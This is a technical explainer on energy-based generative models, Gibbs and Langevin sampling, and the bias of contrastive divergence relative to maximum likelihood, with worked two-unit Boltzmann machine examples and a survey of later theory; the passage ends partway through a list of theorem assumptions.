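# Is a generative model its density or its sampler? Contrastive divergence bias and the auditing of learned generators

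## What do an energy-based model and its sampler each define?

A generative model learns from examples, such as photographs or handwritten digits, and can then produce new items that resemble them. An energy-based model is a generative model defined by a formula for how probable each possible output is. Producing an output takes a separate procedure, the sampler, which in practice almost always stops early. Contrastive divergence trains energy-based models using such a shortened sampler. Geoffrey Hinton proposed it in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (2002) as a substitute for the standard method, which takes more computation. *On Contrastive Divergence Learning* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton, 2005) showed that this kind of training generally settles on different parameters from the ones under which the formula fits the data best.

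### The energy and the normalising constant

The formula gives every possible output x a number E(x), its energy, and turns low energy into high probability:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

The normalising constant Z, called the partition function in physics, is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all possible outputs, or the integral if x is continuous. Dividing exp(−E(x)) by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The resulting distribution p is the model's nominal density, meaning the distribution its parameters define mathematically. Song and Kingma (2021) point out in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* that E itself does not have to be normalised. This is useful because almost any neural network that returns a single number can then serve as the energy, provided Z is finite, but computing p(x) still requires Z.

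A Boltzmann machine is a simple energy-based model whose units are each 0 (off) or 1 (on), with an adjustable weight for each connected pair. The smallest machine that Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton study has two units and one weight w. Its energy is −w when both units are on and 0 otherwise. The states 00, 01 and 10 each contribute exp(0) = 1 to the normalizing constant Z, and 11 contributes exp(w), so Z = 3 + exp(w). If exp(w) = 3, then Z = 6, the state 11 has probability 1/2, and the other three states have probability 1/6 each.

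With n units the sum has 2^n terms. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 units, and 2^784 is about 10^236. Restricted Boltzmann machines split the units into a visible layer, which holds the data, and a hidden layer, with weights only between the layers. This reduces the sum to one over the states of the smaller layer, but the number of terms still grows exponentially with that layer's size. Tieleman (2008), in *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines using Approximations to the Likelihood Gradient*, limited one model of handwritten digits to 25 hidden units so as to calculate its likelihood exactly, which took about two hours. Each additional hidden unit doubles the number of terms, and Tieleman's full-size digit model had 500.

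Approximation is also intractable in general. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines are Hard to Approximately Evaluate or Simulate*, proved that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the probability a restricted Boltzmann machine assigns to an n-bit input to within a factor of exp(Kn), however large the constant K. Under a similar assumption, no efficient algorithm can always sample from a distribution even roughly close to the machine's. These are worst-case results for machines whose weights may grow faster than n, and a particular trained machine may be much easier to evaluate or sample from.

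Comparing the densities at two points x and y is still easy, because Z cancels in the ratio p(x)/p(y) = exp(E(y) − E(x)). Samplers for energy-based models rely on this.

### Sampling by repeated random updates

An energy function ranks outputs but, as Chen (2026) notes in *How Generative Models Generate*, provides no direct way to draw one. The usual remedy is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which starts in some state and repeatedly applies a random update, chosen so that in the long run the states follow the nominal density. Gibbs sampling updates one unit at a time, redrawing it from its probability of being on given the current values of all the other units.

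In the two-unit machine with exp(w) = 3, when one unit is off, the other has the same energy on or off, so it turns on with probability 1/2. When one unit is on, the odds that the other turns on are 3 to 1, a probability of 3/4. A sampler that starts at 00 and redraws unit one, then unit two, is at 11 after one pass with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 0.375. This probability rises to 0.492 after two passes and 0.4995 after three, compared with 0.5 under the nominal density.

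The nominal density is the stationary distribution of this chain: if the states already follow it, another update leaves the distribution unchanged. *Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, a tutorial by Fischer and Igel, gives the theorem that makes the method work. A chain on finitely many states approaches its one stationary distribution from any start if it can get from every state to every other and its returns to a state are not limited to multiples of some fixed number of steps greater than one. Gibbs sampling on a Boltzmann machine with finite weights meets these conditions because each redraw has some chance of giving a unit either value.

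The theorem does not guarantee that the chain converges quickly. Suppose the two-unit machine has different energies (adding a bias term for each unit allows this): 0 for the states 00 and 11, where the units agree, and 7 for 01 and 10. The nominal density now gives 00 and 11 a probability of just under half each. But each redraw matches a unit to its neighbour with probability of about 0.999. A chain that starts at 00 will be at 11 after ten passes in fewer than 2% of runs, and it needs around 550 passes on average to reach 11. Outputs collected from these runs after ten passes would therefore suggest that the machine produces almost nothing but 00.

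The mixing time is the number of steps after which the distribution of states is within a fixed threshold of the stationary one, wherever the chain began. For the machine with exp(w) = 3 it is a pass or two; for the machine with the energy gap of 7 it is hundreds. Fischer and Igel explain that in larger machines, big weights push the redraw probabilities towards 0 or 1, which makes the next state predictable and the chain slow. Training tends to make weights bigger. Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021), in *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, accordingly found that mixing times rise as learning goes on, so a number of steps that suffices early in training may be too few later. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton remark that there is no foolproof way to tell whether a chain has reached its stationary distribution.

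For colour images with a neural network as the energy, redrawing one pixel at a time costs too much, as Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2020) observe in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*. Most work on such models uses Langevin dynamics, which moves all the pixels at once, a little way downhill in energy and with some added noise:

new x = x − (ε²/2) × (gradient of E at x) + ε × (Gaussian noise)

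Z does not depend on x, so it does not appear in the gradient. Song and Kingma state that for sampling to be exact, the step size ε must shrink to zero while the number of steps grows without limit. A real run has a finite ε and a finite number of steps. The error from a finite ε is usually small, and an accept-or-reject test can correct it, but stopping before the chain has mixed is a more serious problem.

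### Why maximum likelihood needs the sampler

Training requires samples, as does generating outputs. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a probability model, chooses the parameters under which the nominal density gives the training data the highest probability. Equivalently, it minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over outputs x drawn from p, and is zero only if p and q are the same.

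To climb towards the maximum, one needs the derivative of log p(x) with respect to a parameter θ. Taking logs of the formula for p gives

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z

The derivative of −E(x) is easy. For log Z, differentiate the sum and divide by Z. Each output x then contributes −∂E(x)/∂θ times exp(−E(x))/Z, and the latter factor is just p(x). So the derivative of log Z is minus the average of ∂E/∂θ over the nominal density. Averaging over the training data as well gives the whole gradient:

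gradient = (average of ∂E/∂θ over the nominal density) − (average of ∂E/∂θ over the data)

In a Boltzmann machine the derivative of the energy with respect to the weight between units i and j is −xᵢxⱼ, and the update, with a learning rate η, becomes

change in wᵢⱼ = η × (average of xᵢxⱼ over the data − average of xᵢxⱼ over the nominal density)

Learning compares the averages on the right, called moments, which here are how often two units are on together. If both units are on in 80% of the training examples and the two-unit machine has exp(w) = 3, the difference is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the weight increases. It stops increasing when exp(w) reaches 12, where the nominal density also gives an 80% probability that both units are on.

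Computing the data average requires one pass through the examples. Computing the average over the nominal density requires either a full sum over states or a chain that has run past its mixing time, and this must be repeated at every update because each update changes the density. Hinton noted that even with enough computing power, estimates of this average are noisy because samples from the nominal density come from all over the space, and the noise is worse at some parameter values than at others. This variation in noise pushes the parameters away from the noisy regions even where the true gradient is zero, much as sand on a vibrating sheet of tin collects on the parts that stay still.

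### Where to start the chain

Hinton's proposal was to start the chain at the training examples and stop it almost at once. In a restricted Boltzmann machine one step goes as follows: set the visible units to a training example, draw the hidden units, then redraw the visible units from the hidden ones. The result is a "reconstruction" of the example. Contrastive divergence with n steps, or CD-n, uses these reconstructions in place of samples from the nominal density. For a machine with only visible units the rule is

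change in wᵢⱼ = η × (average of xᵢxⱼ over the data − average of xᵢxⱼ after n steps from the data)

and n is often 1. This saves nearly all the sampling. It also cuts the noise, because a reconstruction lies close to the example it came from, and the difference within such a matched pair varies much less than the difference between an example and an unrelated sample. Hinton compared this to matching patients and controls in a clinical trial.

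The rule's rationale is that if the model were right, the chain would leave the data distribution unchanged, so any systematic drift in the first step is evidence of what is wrong with the parameters. Hinton gave this a formal objective, the KL divergence from the data to the nominal density minus the KL divergence from the reconstructions to the nominal density. The intractable average cancels in the gradient of this difference, but an awkward term remains for how changing the parameters alters the reconstructions. Hinton dropped this term because in simulations it was small and seldom opposed the other terms. The rule in use therefore follows even its own objective only approximately.

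Hinton also knew that a short chain can miss probable states far from the data. If every training example for the earlier machine with the energy gap of 7 is 00, maximum likelihood would lower the weight sharply, because the nominal density has both units on almost half the time and the data never do. A single pass from 00 reaches 11 only about once in 1,100 tries, so CD-1 hardly changes the weight. In his paper, Hinton acknowledges that slow mixing can make the objective small when the model is badly wrong, and he recommends weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero, to keep the chain moving. He also argues that high probability far from the data is unlikely if the energy surface is smooth. However, *Learning Energy-Based Models of High-Dimensional Data*, a set of lecture slides by Hinton, Welling and colleagues, leaves open whether such distant modes cause trouble in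 practice.

Persistent contrastive divergence, which Tieleman introduced for restricted Boltzmann machines, keeps the short run but starts each chain where the previous update left it instead of resetting it. The rule compares the data average with the average over these chains. Since one update changes the parameters only slightly, chains that were close to the old nominal density should be close to the new one. The method becomes exact as the learning rate shrinks towards zero. At an ordinary learning rate, it depends on the chains mixing faster than the parameters change, which is harder to achieve late in training.

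The third possible start is random noise. Decelle and colleagues call it the naive choice and say that people training restricted Boltzmann machines avoided it, because a chain started from noise needs too many steps to reach the model's distribution. In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) started from noise anyway to train image models. At every update they drew fresh noise, ran between 5 and 100 Langevin steps, which is far too few to mix, and updated the parameters as though the results were proper samples. The chains still produced realistic images.

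### Data, nominal density and sampled distribution

There are three distributions to distinguish. The data distribution is that of the training examples. The nominal density is exp(−E(x))/Z, which a correct sampler would reach if it ran forever. The sampled distribution is that of the outputs the sampling procedure actually produces. The parameters alone determine the nominal density, but the sampled distribution also depends on the sampling protocol, which includes the starting distribution, the update rule, the number of steps and numerical settings such as ε. The same parameters therefore have a different sampled distribution for each protocol. For example, a machine trained by CD-1 has one sampled distribution during training, when its chains start at the data, and another when a user without the data starts it from noise. These differences disappear only when the chains run past the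 mixing time.

Researchers differ on which of the two distributions they call "the model". Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton reserve "model distribution" for the nominal density and treat the short chain as a means of learning it. In their work on short runs from noise, Nijkamp and colleagues treat the sampled distribution as what they have learned and discard the nominal density. Both groups train with a truncated chain and a gradient of the same form, and a file of trained parameters looks the same in either case, so the file doesn't show which distribution is meant.

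## Does contrastive divergence end at the maximum-likelihood model?

Contrastive divergence usually does not end at the maximum-likelihood model, though in small models it ends close to it. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton found that contrastive divergence and maximum-likelihood learning converge to different parameters for almost every data distribution. They then measured the difference in models small enough to calculate every average exactly.

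A learning rule settles at a fixed point, where its average parameter update is zero. At the fixed point of maximum likelihood (ML), the moments of the nominal density equal those of the data. At the fixed point of CD-n, the moments of the samples taken after n steps equal those of the data. The CD bias is the difference between the nominal densities at these two fixed points. Running each chain for longer reduces this bias, but running more chains does not, because the bias does not come from the noise of using finitely many chains.

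### A two-unit example

The machine with two units and one weight w is simple enough to solve by hand. In state 01, unit one is off and unit two is on. The probability of this state is p01, and the other three states use the same notation. The only moment is p11, the probability that both units are on.

Let s = 1/(1 + exp(−w)), the probability that a unit comes on in a redraw when its neighbour is on. With the neighbour off, it is still 1/2. Since exp(w) = s/(1 − s), the nominal probability exp(w)/(3 + exp(w)) simplifies to

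nominal p11 = s / (3 − 2s)

Now run one sweep of Gibbs sampling from the data, redrawing unit one and then unit two. Unit one's new value depends only on the old value of unit two, so all that matters about the starting data is how often unit two is on. Call this b = p01 + p11. Unit one comes on with probability (1 − b)/2 + bs, and if it does, unit two comes on with probability s. So

p11 after one sweep = s × [(1 − b)/2 + bs]

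Suppose that a quarter of the training examples are 00, a quarter are 10, half are 11, and none are 01. Then p11 and b are both 0.5. ML requires s/(3 − 2s) = 0.5, so s = 0.75 and w = 1.099. CD-1 requires s × (0.25 + 0.5s) = 0.5, whose positive root is s = 0.781, so w = 1.270.

| | p00 | p01 | p10 | p11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| Nominal density at the ML weight, 1.099 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
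| Nominal density at the CD-1 weight, 1.270 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.543 |
| One sweep from the data at the CD-1 weight | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.140 | 0.500 |

At the CD-1 weight, both units are on in exactly half of the sampler's outputs, as in the data, but the nominal probability of that state is 0.543. Someone who checked the trained machine by repeating the training procedure would miss this discrepancy, which calculating the nominal density would reveal. The sampler matches the data only in how often both units are on, and 18% of its outputs are 01, a state that never occurs in the data.

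The error arises because CD-1 starts its chain from the data and runs it for only one sweep. Unit two is on half of the time in the data, but two thirds of the time under the nominal density at the ML weight. Unit one therefore comes on too rarely in the first redraw, with probability 0.625 instead of 0.667, and the sweep ends at 11 with probability 0.75 × 0.625 = 0.469. This is below the 0.5 in the data, so CD-1 raises the weight until the stronger attraction between the units offsets the error from the starting point. A second sweep removes most of the error here, and CD-2 stops at a weight whose nominal p11 is 0.502.

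### When the bias vanishes

Moving a probability of 1/6 from 00 and 10 to 01 in the data, while leaving p11 at 0.5, makes unit two on two thirds of the time. The nominal density at the ML weight has unit two on equally often. One sweep at that weight gives p11 = 0.75 × (1/6 + 1/2) = 0.5, so CD-1 stops exactly where ML does. This holds however the remaining third of the probability divides between 00 and 10. The machine always gives those two states equal probabilities, so CD-1 can have zero bias even when the model fits the data badly.

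To find all such cases, set the two expressions for p11 equal:

s × [(1 − b)/2 + bs] = s / (3 − 2s)

One solution is s = 0, the limit of an infinitely negative weight, where p11 = 0. Otherwise, dividing by s and rearranging gives

(2s − 1) × b = (2s − 1) / (3 − 2s)

This holds if s = 1/2 or if b = 1/(3 − 2s), the nominal probability that unit two is on. In the first case, w = 0 and p11 = 1/4. With no weight between the units, the result of a single sweep doesn't depend on the data and is already a sample from the nominal density. In the second case, substituting p11 = s/(3 − 2s) gives 3p01 + p11 = 1, so 01 must have a third of the probability that is not on 11.

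Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton report the same three conditions: p11 = 0, p11 = 1/4 and 3p01 + p11 = 1. They picture the possible data distributions as a solid tetrahedron, where each corner gives one state probability 1. Each condition describes a plane that cuts through the tetrahedron or lies along one face. A plane has no volume, so a data distribution picked at random has zero probability of lying on any of them. In that sense, CD-1 is biased for almost every data distribution.

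### The argument for larger machines

With more units, the fixed points are too hard to solve for by hand, so Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton reverse the problem. They fix the weights first and then look for the data distributions that would make learning stop at those weights.

A distribution over v binary units is a list p of 2^v probabilities. Let G be a matrix with one row for each weight and one column for each state. Each entry is minus the derivative of the energy with respect to that weight, evaluated in that state. The product Gp gives the moments. In the two-unit machine, G is the single row (0 0 0 1), so Gp is p11. Let T be the matrix of transition probabilities for one sampling step. If the data distribution is p0, the distribution after one step is Tp0, and its moments are GTp0.

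Write p∞ for the nominal density at the chosen weights. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton define two sets of data distributions:

P0 = all p0 for which Gp0 = Gp∞

P1 = all p0 for which GTp0 = Gp∞

P0 is the set of data distributions whose moments match those of the nominal density. These are exactly the distributions for which maximum likelihood stops at the chosen weights. P1 is the set of distributions whose moments match after one sampling step. CD-1 stops when that step leaves the moments of the data distribution unchanged (Gp0 = GTp0), so for a distribution in P0, it stops at the chosen weights only if the distribution is also in P1.

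Both sets are flat slices through the space of distributions, each defined by one linear equation per weight. Both contain the nominal density p∞, since a sampling step leaves it unchanged. But G and GT are different matrices, so the slices normally lie at different angles and intersect only in a slice of lower dimension. CD is biased for data distributions in P0 that lie outside this intersection.

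The two-unit machine at w = 1.099 shows this with actual numbers. Taking the states in the order 00, 01, 10, 11:

G = (0, 0, 0, 1)

GT = (0.375, 0.5625, 0.375, 0.5625)

Each entry of GT is the probability of reaching 11 in one sweep from the corresponding starting state. P0 is the plane where p11 = 1/2, and P1 is the plane where b = 2/3. They meet in the line where p11 = 1/2 and p01 = 1/6. The training data in the first example have p11 = 1/2 but p01 = 0, so they lie in P0 but not on the line.

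Likewise, if CD-1 stops at some weights, then Gp0 and GTp0 are equal there, but they need not equal Gp∞. In the example, both are 0.5 at the CD-1 weight, while Gp∞ is 0.543.

A rough count shows how exceptional the unbiased cases are. Distributions over v units have 2^v − 1 free dimensions. Belonging to both sets imposes two equations per weight, and letting the weights vary restores one dimension per weight. Unless some of the equations are redundant, the set of unbiased data distributions therefore has one fewer dimension than the whole space for each weight. For the two-unit machine, this removes one of three dimensions and leaves a plane. For a machine with ten visible units, no hidden units and a weight for every pair, it removes 45 of 1,023 dimensions.

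This argument is not specific to Boltzmann machines or Gibbs sampling, and it covers CD-n if T is replaced with T applied n times. It does not rule out special models in which the equations overlap. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton mention one such case, two-dimensional Gaussian Boltzmann machines, for which Williams and Agakov showed in 2002 that CD has no bias.

Because T appears in the condition, the bias depends on the sampler's details as well as on the model and the data. In the two-unit example, redrawing unit two before unit one reverses the direction of the error. CD-1 then stops at w = 1.03, where the nominal p11 is 0.483 instead of 0.543. *Contrastive Topographic Models* (2020) notes that David MacKay's toy examples from 2001 had already shown this dependence on the choice of sampler, though his samplers were unusual.

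### Data that the model can reproduce

The one general exception is a reachable data distribution, meaning one that some setting of the weights reproduces exactly. At that setting the data already follow the nominal density, so contrastive divergence and maximum likelihood both stop changing the weights. Hinton also argued in 2002 that the converse holds if the chain can go from any state to any other in one step. In that case, if one step leaves the data distribution unchanged, the nominal density must already equal the data distribution.

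Real data rarely qualify. For the two-unit machine, a reachable distribution needs 00, 01 and 10 to be exactly equally common. Even a thousand examples drawn from such a machine would almost never contain the three states in equal numbers, so the resulting training set would usually give a small CD bias. (Later consistency theorems, such as those of Glaser, Huang and Gretton (2025), in *Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms*, deal with this favourable situation, in which the true distribution belongs to the model class.)

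For images the mismatch is much larger. A fully visible Boltzmann machine for 28 by 28 black-and-white pixels has 306,936 pairwise weights, while the space of distributions over such images has about 10^236 dimensions. Hidden units allow a machine to represent many more distributions, but Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton hold that real data are nearly always more complicated than any model that is practical to compute with. Practitioners should therefore not expect to meet the case in which CD certainly has no bias.

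### How large is the bias?

The fixed-point argument shows that a bias exists for almost all data but does not give its size. To measure it without sampling noise, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton calculated the full distribution at each step, both for the nominal density and for the chain after one sweep. They used n = 1 throughout because the bias should be greatest there. Both rules started from the same weights and used the same constant learning rate of 0.9.

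The first experiments used fully visible machines with two to ten units, for which ML has a single optimum. CD-1 seems to have a single resting point too. With two units, this follows from the formula above, because p11 after one sweep rises steadily with s and so can equal the data's p11 at only one weight. For three to ten units, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton started CD-1 from many different weights, and it always ended at the same point.

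They had no proof that CD converges in general, though it converged in all their experiments. Sutskever and Tieleman (2010), in *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, proved that the CD-1 update for restricted Boltzmann machines is not the gradient of any function. They also constructed a regularisation term (an extra penalty on the weights) that makes learning cycle forever. Agliari, Lepre and Roscani (2026), in *Classifications in modular restricted Boltzmann machines*, showed that in a set of coupled restricted Boltzmann machines, weights equal to suitably scaled averages of the training examples in each class are nearly stationary under CD-1. In their simulations, learning reached those weights even when the starting values carried no information about the classes. These results support convergence in one structured case but do not compare CD with ML.

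For the two-unit machine, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton drew 10,000 data distributions evenly from the tetrahedron and trained on each with both ML and CD-1. They measured the bias as the symmetrised KL divergence between the two resulting nominal densities. It was almost always less than 5% of the ML model's error, which is the KL divergence from the data to the ML model. In the worked example above, which is typical, the KL error is 0.203 under ML and 0.206 under CD-1, an increase of about 2%. Most of the error comes from the machine's inability to represent the data, which better training would not fix.

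The bias was much larger for some distributions than for others. The worst were mostly near the boundary of the tetrahedron, where at least one state has almost no probability, and especially near its corners. They also tended to be the distributions that ML fitted worst. For instance, if a quarter of the examples are 01 and the rest are 11, the CD-1 condition becomes s² = 0.75. The resulting nominal p11 is 0.683, compared with 0.75 in the data and under ML, and the KL error rises from 0.275 to 0.285. The corner for 11 is an exception, because the machine can fit it arbitrarily closely with a large enough weight.

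This matters because real data lie near the boundary. Most arrangements of black and white pixels never occur as handwritten digits, so nearly all possible states have negligible probability. Randomly sampled data distributions for larger machines almost all fall at a middling distance from the centre of the space, with essentially none near the boundary. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton found a very small bias for nearly all random distributions in these machines, but they recognise that this is weak evidence about real data. They still describe the bias near the boundary as small, based on a much narrower set of cases.

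CD-1 and ML took about the same number of iterations to settle. For one data distribution whose learning curves Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton plotted, the CD-1 error fell close to the ML optimum and then rose slightly. The same happens in the two-unit example. Starting from w = 0, CD-1 passes the ML weight of 1.099 and continues to 1.270, and every update after it passes 1.099 makes the data less probable. Tests of single updates can easily miss this. In Hinton's 2002 test of 1,000 small restricted machines with random weights, one CD-1 update lowered the likelihood in only two of them. Random weights are unlikely to be near a fixed point, where the CD-1 and ML updates point in different directions.

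### Several resting points

Restricted Boltzmann machines complicate the comparison because the likelihood can have several optima. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton therefore studied a few data distributions in detail instead of covering many. Their main example had six visible and four hidden units. To build the data distribution, they took four binary vectors, added a count of 0.1 to each of the 64 possible vectors, and rescaled the result. They describe this distribution as close to the boundary, but if the four vectors are distinct, the other 60 together have about 58% of the probability.

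They started both rules from 60 random sets of weights, some small and some very large. They then started each rule from every optimum the other had found, and repeated this until no new ones appeared. They found 27 optima for ML and 28 for CD-1, and estimated statistically that they had missed three or four of each.

Most of the optima came in pairs. When CD-1 training started from an ML optimum, the weights moved a short distance and stopped, and ML training from that point returned them to the ML optimum. In each pair, the CD-1 model's error was at least as large as the ML model's, but the difference was small. The initial weights affected the final error much more than the learning rule did, so someone who trained once from a random start could have gained more by trying other starts than by replacing CD-1 with exact ML.

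The comparison was between nominal densities throughout. It did not test the separate question of what a CD-trained machine produces when its sampler starts from noise.

### Finishing with maximum likelihood

Since CD-1 tends to stop near an ML optimum, Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton proposed training mostly with CD-1 and then switching to ML. They tested this on more realistic data. They took every 3 by 3 patch from 11,000 images of handwritten digits, each 16 by 16 pixels, and made each pixel black or white, which gave 2,156,000 patches. They then counted how often each of the 512 possible patterns occurred and trained restricted Boltzmann machines with one to eight hidden units on the resulting distribution. This distribution lies on the boundary of the space of distributions.

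Here ML had a single optimum, but CD-1 converged to several points, with a bias that depended on the starting weights. The neat pairing from the earlier experiment did not recur. Still, 1,000 iterations of ML from each of the CD-1 points reached the ML optimum. The error dropped sharply as soon as ML began, which suggests that fewer iterations might have been enough.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton assumed that one iteration of ML takes as long as 20 of CD-1. They describe the combined method as an order of magnitude faster than ML alone for about the same final error. For the full runs, the speedup is slightly smaller, about sevenfold. Ten thousand iterations of CD-1 followed by 1,000 of ML take as long as 30,000 CD-1 iterations, while 10,000 iterations of ML take as long as 200,000.

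The experiment shows that the bias need not be permanent, since it had no lasting effect on the parameters. However, the final phase used exact averages over the nominal density. A large model would need long Markov chains instead, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton acknowledge that this version of ML would also be slightly biased because the chains must be finite. As a more gradual alternative, they suggest increasing n during training.

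### Beyond exact calculation

In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Deep Belief Networks*, Salakhutdinov and Murray (2008) tried that suggestion on restricted Boltzmann machines with 500 hidden units, using 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They estimated the normalising constant Z by annealed importance sampling, which moves in many small steps from an easy distribution to the model's. The average log-probability of a test image was about −125.5 for a machine trained with CD-1 and −105.5 for one trained with CD-3. For a machine trained with n rising gradually from 1 to 25, it was −86.3.

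A gain of 20 in log-probability makes a typical test image almost 500 million times as probable, or about 2.6% more probable per pixel when spread over 784 pixels. Salakhutdinov and Murray concluded that CD-1 is a "rather poor" substitute for ML. They found the same ordering in machines with only 25 hidden units (−151.6 with CD-1 and −143.0 with CD-3), for which they could calculate Z exactly, so errors in estimating Z are unlikely to explain the result. But they had no ML-trained machine of either size for comparison, and some of the difference between CD-1 and CD-3 could come from how far training had progressed rather than where each rule would eventually stop.

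However, "very small" describes the bias only in the machines that Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton tested, the largest of which had ten visible units. The same should not be assumed of a machine with hundreds. In *A Practical Guide to Training Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2010), Hinton recommends raising n gradually during training, because CD-1 becomes a worse approximation to maximum likelihood as the weights grow and mixing slows.

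Hinton's advice also depends on what the machine is for. If its hidden units will only supply features for another network, he considers CD-1 adequate and possibly better than a closer approximation to maximum likelihood, because it preserves most of the information in each example. If the goal is an accurate density, he calls CD-1 "far from optimal" and recommends Tieleman's persistent contrastive divergence.

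## What did later theory establish about the bias?

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton could measure the bias only in machines small enough to enumerate. Other researchers obtained general results, some slightly before 2005 and some much later. They showed that the error in each update shrinks geometrically with the number of sampling steps, and that the bias disappears with enough data if the data come from the model family itself. They also showed that contrastive divergence does not, in general, minimise the objective from which Hinton derived it.

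### Gaussian models with and without bias

David MacKay gave the first counterexamples in a 2001 note, *Failures of the one-step learning algorithm*. He used Gaussian models, as Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2016) explain in *Convergence of Contrastive Divergence Algorithm in Exponential Family*. Depending on the sampler, CD-1 had one fixed point or several, and these were not necessarily the maximum-likelihood (ML) parameters.

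Williams and Agakov (2002), in *An Analysis of Contrastive Divergence Learning in Gaussian Boltzmann Machines*, found no such failure with ordinary Gibbs sampling. Their main case has one visible and one hidden unit, both real-valued. A single weight sets the visible unit's variance, a, and the correlation between the two units, σ. Learning should bring a to the variance of the data, v. The average updates are proportional to

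ML: σ(v − a)

CD-n: σ(v − a)(1 − σ^(4n))

With a correlation of 0.9, the CD-1 update is 34% as large as the ML update, and the CD-5 update is 88% as large. The bias therefore slows learning, but because the extra factor is positive, CD and ML push the weight in the same direction and both stop when a = v. The formula depends on the data only through their variance, so this also holds for non-Gaussian data, as long as some weight gives the right variance.

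Williams and Agakov also confirmed that, as Hinton had expected, a shorter chain always makes the update less noisy when a single chain supplies both sides of the comparison.

### The error in a single update

The binary two-unit machine from the previous section is less fortunate, because its CD-1 update is not zero at the ML weight. An exact expression for this error follows from the likelihood gradient. For any state x,

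derivative of log p(x) = (average of ∂E/∂θ over the nominal density) − ∂E(x)/∂θ

The same equation holds for xₙ, the state that the chain reaches n steps after starting at x. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the intractable average:

derivative of log p(x) = ∂E(xₙ)/∂θ − ∂E(x)/∂θ + derivative of log p(xₙ)

Averaged over the data and the chain's random moves, the first two terms on the right are the CD-n update, and the last term is what the update omits. Bengio and Delalleau derived this kind of expansion for restricted Boltzmann machines in *Justifying and Generalizing Contrastive Divergence* (2009). The omitted term tends to zero as n grows, because the derivative of log p averages to zero over the nominal density. Bengio and Delalleau also found that, in small machines, a parameter's CD update seldom had the opposite sign to its likelihood gradient.

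In *The Convergence of Contrastive Divergences* (2004), Yuille had already worked out how fast the error shrinks. His analysis covers samplers with detailed balance, which means that moves from x to y are exactly as common as moves from y to x under the nominal density. For these samplers, the difference between the data distribution and the nominal density splits into components. Each sampling step multiplies a component by a fixed number, an eigenvalue of the transition matrix with absolute value less than 1. The component whose eigenvalue has the largest absolute value, λ₂, shrinks most slowly, so the error in the update after n sampling steps eventually falls in proportion to |λ₂|ⁿ.

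The fixed-order sweeps of the two-unit machine lack detailed balance, but their error shrinks in the same way. At the ML weight of 1.099, the error is 0.031 after one sweep and 0.002 after two, and each further sweep divides it by 16. In the machine with the energy gap of 7, a sweep removes less than 0.4% of the remaining error.

Yuille also showed that a fixed point is unbiased if and only if the contributions of all these components to the moments cancel there. Akaho and Takabatake, in *Information Geometry of Contrastive Divergence*, state this more simply for models without hidden units. At the ML parameters, the moments after n steps must equal the nominal moments. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton expressed the same requirement with their two intersecting slices.

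Yuille suggested why the bias is often small. After a few steps the samples still resemble the data, whose moments match those of the nominal density at the ML parameters. After many steps the samples follow the nominal density, so the moments match again. The first half of this argument is not very reassuring, because a chain that hardly moves makes the CD update small at every parameter setting. A small update at the ML parameters therefore does not guarantee a fixed point nearby.

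Akaho and Takabatake gave an argument specific to Gibbs sampling. Among all rules for redrawing one unit while leaving the others alone, the Gibbs rule brings the samples closest to the nominal density in KL divergence. Even a short run should therefore move the moments in roughly the right direction. They added that estimates from finitely many samples always fluctuate, and that a bias smaller than these fluctuations matters little.

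In *Bounding the bias of contrastive divergence learning* (2011), Fischer and Igel gave an upper limit on the error for restricted Boltzmann machines. It depends on four quantities:

- the number of sampling steps, n
- the number of units, M
- the largest energy change that switching one unit can cause, Δ
- the distance between the chain's starting distribution and the nominal density

A standard argument shows how such quantities combine. Each redraw gives a unit either value with probability at least 1/(1 + exp(Δ)). A full sweep can therefore reach every state, and it removes at least a fraction exp(−MΔ) of the distance to the nominal density. After n sweeps, the remaining distance is at most

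(starting distance) × (1 − exp(−MΔ))ⁿ

For the two-unit machine at the ML weight, exp(−MΔ) is 1/9, so the argument guarantees that each sweep reduces the error by at least 11%. Each further sweep actually removes 94%. For a machine with 784 visible and 500 hidden units, the guaranteed fraction is about 10^(−558) even if Δ is only 1. The bound is too loose to certify a trained image model, but it does show why the bias becomes harder to control as training makes the weights larger, since larger weights increase Δ.

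### Learning from data that the model generated

Limits on the error of one update do not determine where learning ends. Yuille gave conditions under which CD converges with probability 1. The learning rate must fall as 1/t, where t is the number of updates; the derivatives of the energy must have a finite limit; and the average update must point strongly enough towards the solution. Jiang and colleagues object that, for continuous data, the conditions for reaching the correct solution hold with probability zero, because they require an average over a random sample to equal a fixed number exactly.

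Jiang and colleagues instead asked whether CD is statistically consistent. If N training examples come from the model itself, with true parameters θ*, a consistent method recovers θ* as N grows.

Their 2016 theorem shows that the answer is yes for exponential families, which are models whose energy is a sum of fixed functions of x, weighted by the parameters. Boltzmann machines without hidden units are exponential families, but restricted Boltzmann machines and typical neural-network energies are not. In an exponential family the likelihood has a single peak, so there is only one ML solution to compare with.

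The theorem has several further assumptions:

- The parameters stay within a bounded region that has θ* in its interior.
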